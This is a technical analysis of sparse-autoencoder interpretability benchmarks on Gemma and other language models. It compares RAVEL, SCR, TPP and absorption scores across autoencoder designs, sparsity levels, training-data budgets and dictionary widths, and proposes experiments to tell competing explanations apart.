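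Half of these SAEs are ReLU SAEs, and SAEs of the same design are not independent evidence. Without the ReLU SAEs, RAVEL and loss recovered correlate at 0.83 over 12 SAEs, but those SAEs have only two L0 levels, and both quantities are higher at the higher level. Among the six SAEs with an L0 of about 80, the correlation is 0.62, but with six points it would need to be 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The six SAEs with an L0 of 160 are not useful for this comparison because five of them have the same loss recovered to three decimal places.

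One could also defend the merging explanation by arguing that L0 means something different for a ReLU SAE. Without a threshold, a ReLU latent can fire weakly when its concept is absent. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 564 may therefore have far fewer useful active latents, and could have a similar merging problem to a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 81.

Absorption is a more direct check because it is a kind of merging that SAEBench measures. In the ReLU SAEs with 16k latents, the absorption rate falls from 0.27 at an L0 of 84 to 0.05 at 1,290, as Karvonen and colleagues would predict. But across all 24 SAEs, low absorption is only weakly associated with a high RAVEL score (rank correlation 0.19). For example, the Matryoshka SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 80 has an absorption rate of 0.007 and a RAVEL score of 0.560, while the ReLU SAE with 65k latents and an L0 of 1,924 has a higher absorption rate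 (0.212) and also a higher RAVEL score (0.683). However, the absorption test uses first letters, and an SAE could keep first letters separate while merging countries with languages.

Adding the error back often lowered the score slightly, which is evidence against one version of the reconstruction explanation. If poor reconstruction lowered the score simply by damaging the activation, adding the error back should have raised it. The drop fits better with missing information, since a mask cannot change facts that lie in the error. Karvonen and colleagues do not say at which L0 values they tried this, and the effect could differ at an L0 of 20, where the error is largest.

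TPP doesn't settle the question either. Its scores rise with L0 on Gemma, and damage to the activation can't explain this because TPP adds the reconstruction error back. Information missing from the latents could explain the rise, since deleting latents leaves the error untouched. Merging could also explain it. Neither accounts for the opposite trend on Qwen3-8B.

### An experiment that would separate them

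The edited activation in RAVEL is a sum of two parts:

$$\tilde x = \hat x + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(s \odot (f(x') - f(x))\big)$$

The first part is the reconstruction of Paris, and the second is the change that the mask makes. Nothing requires both to come from the same SAE. An experimenter could take two SAEs of one design and width, with L0 values of 40 and 400, and score all four combinations, retraining the mask each time:

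| | Change from the L0 = 40 SAE | Change from the L0 = 400 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the L0 = 40 SAE | ordinary RAVEL | mixed |
| Reconstruction from the L0 = 400 SAE | mixed | ordinary RAVEL |

If most of the gain comes from switching to the better reconstruction, the low score at L0 = 40 is due to damage to the base activation. If most of it comes from switching the change Δ, the low score is due to the latents.

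A poor Δ could still have two causes. To tell them apart, the experimenter could copy all of Tokyo's latents in the sparser SAE and count how often the answer becomes "Japan". If it rarely does, the latents do not contain enough information about the country. If it usually does, but every mask that changes the country also disturbs the language, the latents merge the two concepts.

An easier check would be to publish the empty-edit score for each SAE, as Chaudhary and Geiger did for GPT-2 small. If that score rises with L0 about as fast as the RAVEL score does, better reconstruction is enough to explain the trend.

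### Better reconstruction at the same L0

If reconstruction drives the RAVEL score, the designs that reconstruct best at a given L0 should also rank highest on disentanglement.

At L0 values below 100, Karvonen and colleagues found a clear order in loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences faded, leaving only p-annealing and ReLU clearly behind.

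ReLU also comes last on the disentanglement tests RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But Matryoshka, which ranks fifth of seven on reconstruction, has the best score on all three tests for L0 values between 40 and 200. Its lead often disappears at higher L0.

Karvonen and colleagues show the scores as charts and do not rank the five designs in between, but the first and last places already limit how well the two orders can agree. Suppose the other five keep the same order as on reconstruction. BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated then each drop one place, Matryoshka moves up four, and the remaining two stay where they are. With $d$ as the change in rank, the rank correlation is

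$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (4 \times 1^2 + 4^2)}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.64$$

If the five are in reverse order, the correlation is −0.21. The true value lies between −0.21 and 0.64. Even 0.64 could easily be due to chance, because the 5% significance threshold for seven designs is 0.79.

Differences in the middle of the ranking probably mean little. In a March 2025 update to the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, gated and JumpReLU SAEs were often hard to tell apart on their tests. These designs differ clearly in reconstruction at low L0, so a modest improvement in reconstruction does not reliably produce a measurable improvement in disentanglement.

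In the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues, at an L0 of about 80, RAVEL scores follow reconstruction with 16k latents but not with 65k. With 16k, BatchTopK and JumpReLU score 0.573 and 0.572 and recover 98.7% of the loss, while Matryoshka scores 0.560 and recovers 98.5%. With 65k, Matryoshka scores highest, at 0.607 against 0.584 and 0.582 for the other two, but recovers less of the loss (98.7% against 99.0%). Its lead of 0.023 is slightly below the threshold of 0.025 based on the seeds of Vafaii and colleagues, so it would be too small to trust on its own, but the suite shows the same ordering.

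The soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are another exception. They explained 7 percentage points less variance than fully trained SAEs but scored no visibly worse on RAVEL. Reconstruction therefore predicts large differences in score, such as those between a ReLU SAE and the rest or between an L0 of 20 and one of 400, but it poorly predicts the smaller differences between good designs at the same L0.

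One reason may be that both reconstruction measures average over everything in the text, and a city's language is a tiny part of what an activation contains. Two SAEs can recover the same share of the loss while one loses facts about cities and the other loses punctuation. Measuring how many city questions the model still answers correctly after reconstruction would be closer to what RAVEL requires and might predict the score better.

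### More training data at the same L0

Varying the amount of training data can also change reconstruction while the design, width and L0 stay fixed. Ghosh and colleagues trained on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from a 500-million-token run (5, 25 or 50 million tokens) and compared the results with the full run.

For the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, L0 stayed almost the same at every token budget. Increasing the budget from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised loss recovered in all 12 cases, by 0.008 on average, and raised the RAVEL score in 11 of the 12, by 0.032 on average. If more data made no difference to the RAVEL score, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

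Most of the RAVEL gain came early. Between 25 and 500 million tokens, only seven of the 12 scores rose, and the average gain was 0.006. Loss recovered also changed little over that range. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues scored their own TopK and ReLU SAEs during training, many scores had made most of their progress by 50 million tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues describe RAVEL as non-monotonic in the amount of data, and scores do sometimes fall from one data budget to the next. For example, BatchTopK SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 of 160 scored 0.599, 0.633, 0.616 and 0.619 at the four budgets. With only one SAE per budget, drops of this size could be training noise. The rise from the smallest budget to the largest is more consistent than their description suggests.

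The ReLU SAEs fit as well. From 5 to 500 million tokens, nine of the 12 gained on RAVEL. The three that lost, by 0.007 to 0.019, were among the SAEs with the highest L0, and their loss recovered was already at least 0.993 after 5 million tokens. They had almost no reconstruction left to gain. (L0 itself shifted with the amount of data in the ReLU SAEs, so this comparison is less clean.)

Ghosh and colleagues also selected activations by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours unusual ones. At 5 million tokens, the 12 BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs trained on these activations all reconstructed worse than those trained on a random sample. Eleven of them also scored lower on RAVEL, and the average drop across all 12 was 0.023. Their L0 on ordinary text was about a third lower, probably because the selected activations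 had 29% larger norms on average and the thresholds adjusted to them. The lower scores could therefore come from either the greater sparsity or the worse reconstruction.

Training on more data changes which latents the SAE learns as well as how well it reconstructs. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of an SAE trained on fewer tokens with one from the full run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with cosines above 0.7. For BatchTopK, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU, the share rose from 28% after 5 million tokens to 47% after 50 million.

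The 50-million-token BatchTopK SAEs nevertheless scored within 0.02 of the full runs on RAVEL. Two SAEs can score nearly the same while sharing fewer than a third of their latents. Some mismatch would occur even with equal amounts of data. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose that found substantially different latents when only the training seed changed. Someone who wants to study a particular latent can't assume from a stable RAVEL score that the latent would reappear if they trained the SAE again.

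## How the scores differ between autoencoder designs

In the SAEBench suite, Matryoshka SAEs score highest on RAVEL, SCR and TPP at L0 values between 40 and 200, ReLU SAEs score lowest, and the other five designs fall in between. The Matryoshka lead is wide on SCR but narrow on RAVEL, where BatchTopK SAEs match Matryoshka SAEs at higher L0 values.

### The gaps on RAVEL

Karvonen and colleagues publish the suite's RAVEL scores as charts, but Ghosh and colleagues give numbers for four of the designs. They used the same batch size, warm-up and training length for all four, so the main difference left at a given L0 is the design. These are the RAVEL scores with 16k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

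| L0 | ReLU | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 80 | 0.484 | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
| about 160 | 0.521 | 0.604 | 0.619 | 0.610 |

In each row, the three newer designs score within 0.015 of one another, less than the roughly 0.025 needed to tell two individual SAEs apart. The ReLU SAE scores 0.08 to 0.09 below their average, almost a quarter of the usable range. At an L0 of about 80, it scores below 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, so its poor reconstruction lowers the score more than the edits raise it.

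Although ReLU SAEs do worse on some measures, Karvonen and colleagues found that they did best of all seven designs on sparse probing with a single latent, at 65k latents and an L0 above 200. An SAE can therefore have a latent that is good at recognising a concept and still be poor at editing that concept.

The order of the middle five designs depends on the measure. For example, gated SAEs recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs, but p-annealing SAEs have less absorption.

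Matryoshka does not lead in the table above. Its lead of 0.023 over BatchTopK at an L0 of about 80 appears only with 65k latents. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues likewise say that Matryoshka's advantages are clearest at 65k and may shrink or vanish at smaller widths.

That lead is only 6% of the usable range, which is too small to trust from one pair of SAEs. The SAEBench suite adds some support because it has three target L0 values between 40 and 200 (40, 80 and 160). If all seven designs were equally good and the noise were independent, the chance of the same design coming first at all three would be 7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 2%, so the lead is probably real.

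### The wider gap on SCR

Karvonen and colleagues put Matryoshka's margin on SCR and absorption at 30–40%. The margin is wider for the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues. With 65k latents and 20 deletions, Matryoshka scored 0.433 and BatchTopK 0.261 at an L0 of about 80, a margin of 66%. At an L0 of about 160, they scored 0.352 and 0.202, a margin of 74%.

Scoring noise could explain at most 0.03 of the 0.17 gap. It is less clear how much SCR varies between retrained copies of one SAE, but the designs rank in the same order at both L0 values and in the separately trained SAEBench suite. The order also holds for 5 to 50 deletions and changes only at 500.

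A small part of the gap may build up during training, when SCR with few deletions falls for BatchTopK SAEs but not for Matryoshka SAEs. At the steeper slope Chanin measured, a BatchTopK SAE's SCR would fall by about 0.03 over 500 million tokens.

Nesting pushes a Matryoshka SAE to give a general concept such as gender its own latent early in the dictionary. This helps on SCR, which deletes only a fixed number of latents, so Matryoshka's wide margin there does not mean that it separates concepts far better. RAVEL's mask has no such limit, so gathering a concept into fewer latents would hardly affect the RAVEL score.

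For someone who wants to inspect and edit latents by hand, needing fewer of them is still a real advantage.

Matryoshka SAEs also have the highest TPP scores, but TPP is noisy, so this is weak evidence. TPP works a little better with the 20 deletions SAEBench uses than with more, since Chanin found that scores with up to 20 deletions rose during training for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

### The exception of Pythia-160M

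Karvonen and colleagues found no SCR advantage for Matryoshka on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model than Gemma-2-2B. The patterns for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differed between the two models, while the reconstruction results looked much the same.

Their explanation is that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly. This fits the unchanged reconstruction results, because reconstruction can be measured without labelled concepts.

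The SCR formula may be a second reason. It divides the accuracy regained through the deletion by the gap in accuracy between the biased probe and an unbiased one. A random error of 1 percentage point in accuracy changes the score by 0.03 when that gap is 35 points, but by 0.10 when the unbiased probe also does badly and the gap is only 10 points. A change of 0.10 is enough to hide a moderate difference between designs.

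Karvonen and colleagues did not test their explanation separately. Comparing the accuracy of the unbiased probes on the two models would be a simple first check. Until SCR results for each design are available for more large models, estimates of the size of Matryoshka's lead depend mostly on results from Gemma-2-2B.

### Matryoshka against BatchTopK with five seeds

Bussmann and colleagues, who designed the Matryoshka SAE, report that it produces more disentangled representations and is better at erasing chosen concepts. On SynthSAEBench, where the correct answers are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did best, but another team found that it did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds at each L0 value from 15 to 45. In their tests, JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored about the same, and Matryoshka did worse at the lowest L0 values, which they attributed to dead latents.

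The best RAVEL comparison on a real language model comes from Vafaii and colleagues, who trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with five seeds each. The table shows the averages and standard deviations across seeds for their SAEs with 65k latents. The last row is a single JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, which they scored the same way.

| Design | L0 | Cause | Isolation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
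| BatchTopK | 400 | 0.700 ± 0.015 | 0.781 ± 0.012 | 0.740 ± 0.003 |
| BatchTopK | 800 | 0.712 ± 0.006 | 0.777 ± 0.008 | 0.745 ± 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 400 | 0.704 ± 0.007 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.737 ± 0.004 |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 297 | 0.702 | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Matryoshka has no clear lead over BatchTopK at any width. At an L0 of 400, BatchTopK scores 0.003 higher, with a standard error of √((0.003² + 0.004²) / 5) ≈ 0.002, so the two designs are level. With each design at its better L0, BatchTopK leads by 0.008, or 2.8 standard errors, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce. At the other widths, BatchTopK is level with Matryoshka at 16k (0.729 against 0.731) and ahead by 0.012 at 131k and 0.005 at 524k.

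These results are consistent with SAEBench, where Matryoshka's lead often disappears above an L0 of 200. They show that an SAE can reach the highest RAVEL scores without nesting. The Gemma Scope SAE is further evidence of this, since its older design matches or beats both newer ones at a lower L0, though it had 160 times as much training data.

The two teams also trained their SAEs differently. Vafaii and colleagues used 50 million tokens instead of 500 million. They also whitened the activations first, transforming them so that every direction varies equally and independently. Without whitening, the few directions that vary most dominate the squared error. Whitening gives directions that originally varied little equal weight in the error, which might help the SAE preserve specific facts such as a city's language.

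Their version of the Matryoshka SAE also has fewer nested levels than the original, which may reduce its advantage. At 65k it has three levels, of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, while Bussmann and colleagues used five, starting at 2,048. At 16k it has only two.

A direct test would be to train both designs at an L0 of 80, with 65k latents and five seeds each. If the scores varied as little between seeds as they do in the table, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.003, and a true gap of 0.023 would be easy to detect.

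### BeFOND, a design without an encoder

Vafaii and colleagues ran this comparison to provide baselines for BeFOND, their own design, which has much higher RAVEL scores. BeFOND keeps the dictionary of directions but replaces the trained encoder with an iterative procedure, run separately on each activation, that finds the active latents.

An ordinary encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation. When directions overlap, this sum also includes signal from other concepts. For example, if the directions for "France" and "Belgium" overlap, a token that is only about France still gives the Belgium latent a strong signal. BeFOND reduces that signal once the France latent has accounted for it, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

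Each latent *i* has a direction $\phi_i$ and a probability $r_i$ of being on. In the basic version of the method, with noise of variance 1, the adjustments settle where

$$u_i = u_{0,i} + \phi_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)\, r_j, \qquad r_i = \sigma(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the latent's log-odds of being on, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The first term, $u_{0,i}$, reflects how often the latent is on overall. The second measures how well the latent's direction matches the activation, and the third corrects for the direction's length. The sum removes what the other active latents already explain.

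Take two directions of length 6 with a cosine of 0.7, both with $u_0 = -5$, and an activation that lies exactly on the France direction:

1. France matches the activation with 6 × 6 = 36, so its log-odds are −5 + 36 − 18 = 13 and it is almost certainly on.
2. Belgium matches with 0.7 × 36 = 25.2. On its own, its log-odds would be −5 + 25.2 − 18 = 2.2, a probability of 90%.
3. With France on, the sum subtracts another 25.2. Belgium's log-odds fall to −23 and it switches off.

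In practice, all latents adjust at the same time. The France latent rises faster because it matches better, and it suppresses the Belgium latent as it rises. For the scores below, Vafaii and colleagues ran ten rounds of adjustment and set every latent with a probability below 50% to zero.

An ordinary encoder could handle this one case with a higher threshold, but the right threshold depends on which other concepts are present. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two directions overlap without being parallel, no fixed function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability for every activation. ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK encoders all compute functions of this kind.

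BeFOND also changes how fast the autoencoder learns each direction. In ordinary gradient descent, a direction gets updates in proportion to how often its concept occurs, so the autoencoder learns a concept on one token in 10,000 1,000 times more slowly than a concept on one token in ten. BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update by its effect on the probabilities the model assigns. Under some simplifying assumptions, this cancels the effect of frequency exactly, so the autoencoder learns rare and common concepts at the same rate. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, reduces the difference but, according to the BeFOND analysis, leaves at least its square root, a factor of about 32 in this example.

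With 65k latents, BeFOND scored 0.814 on RAVEL, and its three seeds differed by less than 0.001. Both halves of the score improved, to 0.789 for cause and 0.840 for isolation. BeFOND beat the best BatchTopK SAEs by 0.069, three times Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK in the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues. On a scale where an edit with no effect is 0% and the trained directions are 100%, BeFOND reaches 85% and BatchTopK 66%.

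The source of the gain is less clear. Inferring the latents iteratively does not seem to be enough alone. Vafaii and colleagues tested a baseline that does this but learns its directions with Adam, and it scored only 0.733. That baseline also had a different batch size and extra safeguards against unstable training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule.

A higher L0 is another possible explanation, since BeFOND has no preset L0 and the results don't list one. But it probably explains little, because doubling BatchTopK's L0 from 400 to 800 raised its score by only 0.005.

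BeFOND's latents are not clearly better at recognising concepts at this width. With one latent, its sparse probing accuracy was 0.776, against 0.772 for Matryoshka, a difference within the noise. With five latents, BatchTopK was slightly ahead (0.814 against 0.812). The RAVEL gain might therefore come from how sets of latents combine in an edit rather than from cleaner single latents. On synthetic data, however, BeFOND's directions matched the true features better than those of any baseline, with an average cosine of 0.90 when it had as many latents as there were features.

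BeFOND trains more slowly than BatchTopK. On eight H200 graphics processors, one million tokens took BeFOND 119 seconds at 65k and BatchTopK 9 seconds. In the time BeFOND takes to train on 50 million tokens, BatchTopK could train on about 650 million. The extra data would probably not close the gap in scores, because the Gemma Scope SAE in the table reached only 0.749 after 8 billion tokens.

All of these scores come from BeFOND's designers and cover only one layer of one language model. No experiment has shown whether the lead would remain if RAVEL's mask could select only a few latents.

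### Less absorption without a higher RAVEL score

Feature splitting and absorption are the usual explanation for poor disentanglement, and Matryoshka was designed to reduce both. If they cause low RAVEL scores, another method that reduces them should raise the scores too. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this by adding one penalty to a BatchTopK SAE and changing nothing else.

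C2R stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. The usual sparsity rules look at how many latents each token uses, or at the total over a batch. The new penalty looks at how each latent's activity is distributed over the tokens of a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C2R}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big)$$

Here *k* is the number of latents, $z_i$ lists latent *i*'s activations on every token in the batch, and *j*(*i*) is the latent whose direction is most similar to latent *i*'s. The factor $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, so unrelated latents have almost no penalty.

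Splitting one latent into two increases the norm penalty. If one latent fires with strength 1 on four tokens, its norm is √4 = 2. If two latents with the same direction each fire with strength 1 on two of those tokens, their norms add up to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't favor one latent over two.

The toy dictionary with "Asia" and "India" shows how C2R affects absorption. In this example, 5 of 100 tokens are about India and 20 are about other parts of Asia. In the desired dictionary, the two directions are at right angles, so ρ is 0 and the pair has no penalty. With absorption, the India latent points halfway between the two directions, so ρ² is 0.5. The Asia latent fires on 20 tokens with strength 1, and the India latent fires on 5 tokens with strength √2. The penalty for this pair is 0.5 × (√20 + √10) ≈ 3.8. C2R is therefore lower for the desired dictionary,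 unlike the L1 penalty.

Jin and colleagues' proof that the penalty discourages absorption applies only when the general concept is strong enough compared with the specific one. They checked 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption in trained SAEs and found that 88.1% met the condition.

The main SAEs had 65k latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 100, averaged over five seeds, C2R cut the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066 without harming reconstruction. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the penalty. Absorption also fell on Llama-3-8B, from 0.147 to 0.041.

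The evidence on splitting is weaker. The average number of latents per first letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04. That is a drop from two or three split letters out of 26 to about one, and the 95% intervals overlap.

On RAVEL, C2R and plain BatchTopK scored about the same at all four L0 values tested, from 60 to 120. SCR and TPP, however, were higher with C2R. The table also includes OrtSAE, a related design that penalises latents for having similar directions:

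| Design | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.268 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

Designs with less absorption have higher SCR scores, except that TopK and BatchTopK are in the reverse order. The rank correlation is 0.9 in the expected direction, but with only five designs, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. TPP scores follow the absorption order exactly, but most of the differences between designs are within the metric's usual noise. The SCR scores are much lower than those reported by Ghosh and colleagues, so they are useful only for comparisons within the table.

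Absorption therefore seems to matter for SCR and much less for RAVEL, possibly because of how the two tests select latents. If the India latent has absorbed part of "Asia", RAVEL's mask, which is trained to edit the continent, can copy the India latent as well. SCR makes this harder because it edits only a fixed number of latents. RAVEL scores also tend to follow reconstruction quality, which C2R leaves unchanged.

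Alternatively, C2R may have reduced absorption for first letters, which the absorption test measures, but not for countries and continents, which RAVEL measures. The SCR results are some evidence against this, because they improved even though they concern gender and sentiment rather than first letters. Measuring absorption on the RAVEL cities would settle the question.

In either case, the C2R result weakens the idea that Matryoshka's RAVEL lead comes from lower absorption, because cutting absorption by two-thirds had no visible effect on RAVEL. However, noise could hide an effect of 0.01 or 0.02, which is about the size of Matryoshka's lead.

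### Why default settings give misleading rankings

All of these comparisons depend on matching L0, and default settings do not match it. The same penalty strength produces a different L0 in each design that relies on a penalty. Bussmann and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of JumpReLU picked the SAEs closest to the desired sparsity and so compared designs at significantly different L0 values.

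A difference in L0 can easily outweigh the effect of the design. For Gemma Scope SAEs of width 65k, Vafaii and colleagues measured RAVEL scores of 0.677 at an L0 of 38, 0.704 at 72 and 0.735 at 141. Each approximate doubling of L0 added about 0.03, more than Matryoshka's lead of 0.023. If one design's default gave an L0 of 70 and another's gave 140, the second would probably score higher on RAVEL even if the designs were equally good. The same difference in L0 could have the opposite effect on SCR, since the Matryoshka SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues scored 0.08 lower at an L0 of 160 than at 80.

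One remedy is to adjust the penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this automatically for their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Another is to train each design at several L0 values, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, and compare the curves. To estimate the Gemma Scope score at an L0 of 100, for example, one can interpolate on a logarithmic scale between the neighbours at 72 and 141:

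$$0.704 + \frac{\ln(100/72)}{\ln(141/72)} \times (0.735 - 0.704) \approx 0.719$$

Even at matched L0, a poor training recipe for one design can make the comparison misleading. In the first SAEBench release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then trained ReLU SAEs with a better recipe, and these had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents.

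## How the scores change with dictionary width

A wider dictionary improves reconstruction in every design but lowers SCR in most of them when the number of deletions stays the same. RAVEL scores rise slightly up to about 65k latents and then change little, except in BeFOND, where they keep rising. The fall in SCR may mean that concepts become harder to separate, or only that each concept takes up more latents.

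### From 4k to 65k latents in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues compared widths of 4k, 16k and 65k by averaging the scores of SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Wider SAEs of every design generally recovered more of the loss, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. Absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR with a fixed number of deletions fell with width for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

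According to the main text, Matryoshka is the only design whose disentanglement scores improve with width. According to the caption of a chart comparing 16k and 65k, however, ReLU also improved on SCR. Both statements could be true if ReLU's score fell more between 4k and 16k than it rose afterwards. The ReLU averages may also be hard to compare across widths, because ReLU SAEs can miss their L0 targets by different amounts.

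For the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues with an L0 of about 80, increasing the dictionary width from 16k to 65k raised the RAVEL score by about 0.01 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU and by 0.047 for Matryoshka. Only the Matryoshka gain is larger than the difference of about 0.025 needed to tell two individual SAEs apart.

All the SAEs in the SAEBench suite were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so wider dictionaries had less data per latent. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in a 4k SAE (500 million × 80 / 4,096), but only 610,000 times in a 65k SAE. Some of the fall in SCR could therefore come from undertrained latents.

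Too little training is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores at larger widths. Matryoshka SAEs had the same data and did not get worse as they got wider. Chanin found that SCR with 10 deletions fell during training for BatchTopK SAEs, so more training would not necessarily raise it. The Gemma Scope SAEs provide a further check because they had far more data.

### The Gemma Scope series up to a million latents

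For a few layers, Gemma Scope includes SAEs with widths from 16k to 1M. The 16k SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those from 32k to 524k on 8 billion, and the 1M SAEs on 16 billion. A 65k SAE in this series therefore had about 122,000 training tokens per latent, the same as a 4k SAE in the SAEBench suite.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the Gemma Scope SAEs on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. In both models, loss recovered improved with width, while SCR, TPP and absorption got worse. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on much more data than the SAEBench suite, so a shortage of data in that suite cannot fully explain the pattern. However, the Gemma Scope SAEs still had less data per latent at larger widths.

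RAVEL seems to be missing from this comparison. The captions refer to all eight of the benchmark's metrics but list only seven, and RAVEL is absent from both that list and the summary of trends. Vafaii and colleagues later measured RAVEL for the layer 12 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B.

### One pair of SAEs in detail

Chanin scored the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times each, with every deletion budget. The usual reliability thresholds are for single runs, but these scores are averages over five. If $s_{16}$ and $s_{65}$ are the standard deviations for the two SAEs, the smallest reliable difference between the averages is

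$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.306 \times \sqrt{\frac{s_{16}^2 + s_{65}^2}{5}}$$

where 2.306 is the cut-off of the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom.

| Score | 16k | 65k | Change | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 | 0.003 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 50 deletions | 0.410 | 0.349 | −0.061 | 0.028 |
| SCR, 100 deletions | 0.347 | 0.364 | +0.017 | 0.027 |
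| SCR, 500 deletions | 0.302 | 0.351 | +0.049 | 0.044 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.037 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.019 |
| TPP, 100 deletions | 0.220 | 0.157 | −0.063 | 0.034 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 0.400 | 0.345 | −0.055 | 0.012 |

With 10 deletions, the drop in SCR is nine times the threshold, but the difference in TPP could be noise. With 500 deletions, the 65k SAE scores higher on SCR, but the gap is only just above the threshold. If each SAE had a single run, the threshold would be at least 0.086 and the gap would fall below it.

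The RAVEL gain is reliable for these two SAEs, but width may not have caused it, because retraining either SAE could change its score by more than 0.010. The drop in SCR is much larger and matches the trend Karvonen and colleagues found in other SAEs.

The two SAEs also differ slightly in L0. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their benchmark results, gives an L0 of 80 for the 16k SAE (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*), and its file name for the 65k SAE gives an average L0 of 72. Chanin seems to have scored these SAEs, because Vafaii and colleagues measured RAVEL scores of 0.696 and 0.704, almost the same as Chanin's, for Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 values of 82 and 72.

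Chanin measured an L0 of about 125 for the 16k SAE. Part of the gap might come from counting the special token at the start of each text, which SAEBench leaves out. The labels from the Gemma Scope release, 82 and 72, are safer for comparing the two widths than a mix of measurements.

The difference in L0, 72 versus 82, is too small to explain the fall in SCR. In the 65k BatchTopK SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 lowered SCR by 0.059. Going from 72 to 82 is about a fifth of a doubling, so it should lower SCR by only about 0.01. This effect would also favor the sparser SAE, which here has the lower SCR.

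On RAVEL, the 65k SAE's lower L0 probably makes the gain from width look smaller than it is. Interpolating between the 65k SAEs with L0 values of 72 and 141 gives a score of about 0.710 at an L0 of 82, which is 0.014 higher than the 16k SAE's score.

### Less separable concepts or more latents per concept

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting causes the fall in SCR. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for "female", while a larger one has separate latents for "she", for women's first names and for words such as "actress". Deleting any one of these new latents may still remove only information about gender. But deleting ten latents now removes a smaller part of the concept, and the probe can still use the rest.

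Absorption would cause a different problem. If the latent for "nurse" absorbs "female", deleting that latent removes information about both the profession and the gender. No choice of latents can then remove one without the other, and allowing more deletions does not help.

The two explanations predict different results as the budget grows. If concepts are less separable, the wider SAE should do worse even at its best budget. If each concept is only spread over *r* times as many clean latents, the wider SAE should reach the same score with *r* times as many deletions:

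$$\mathrm{SCR}_{65k}(rN) \approx \mathrm{SCR}_{16k}(N)$$

We can estimate *r* from Chanin's scores. The 16k SAE scores 0.132 with 2 deletions, 0.215 with 5 and 0.287 with 10. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, the 65k SAE needs about 6, 14 and 26 deletions to match these scores, roughly three times as many in each case.

If *r* = 3 also holds for larger budgets, the whole curve for the 65k SAE should follow from the curve for the 16k SAE. The last column of the table gives the interpolated score of the 16k SAE with a third as many deletions:

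| Deletions | 16k, measured | 65k, measured | 65k, predicted with *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.245 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.343 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.389 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.333 |

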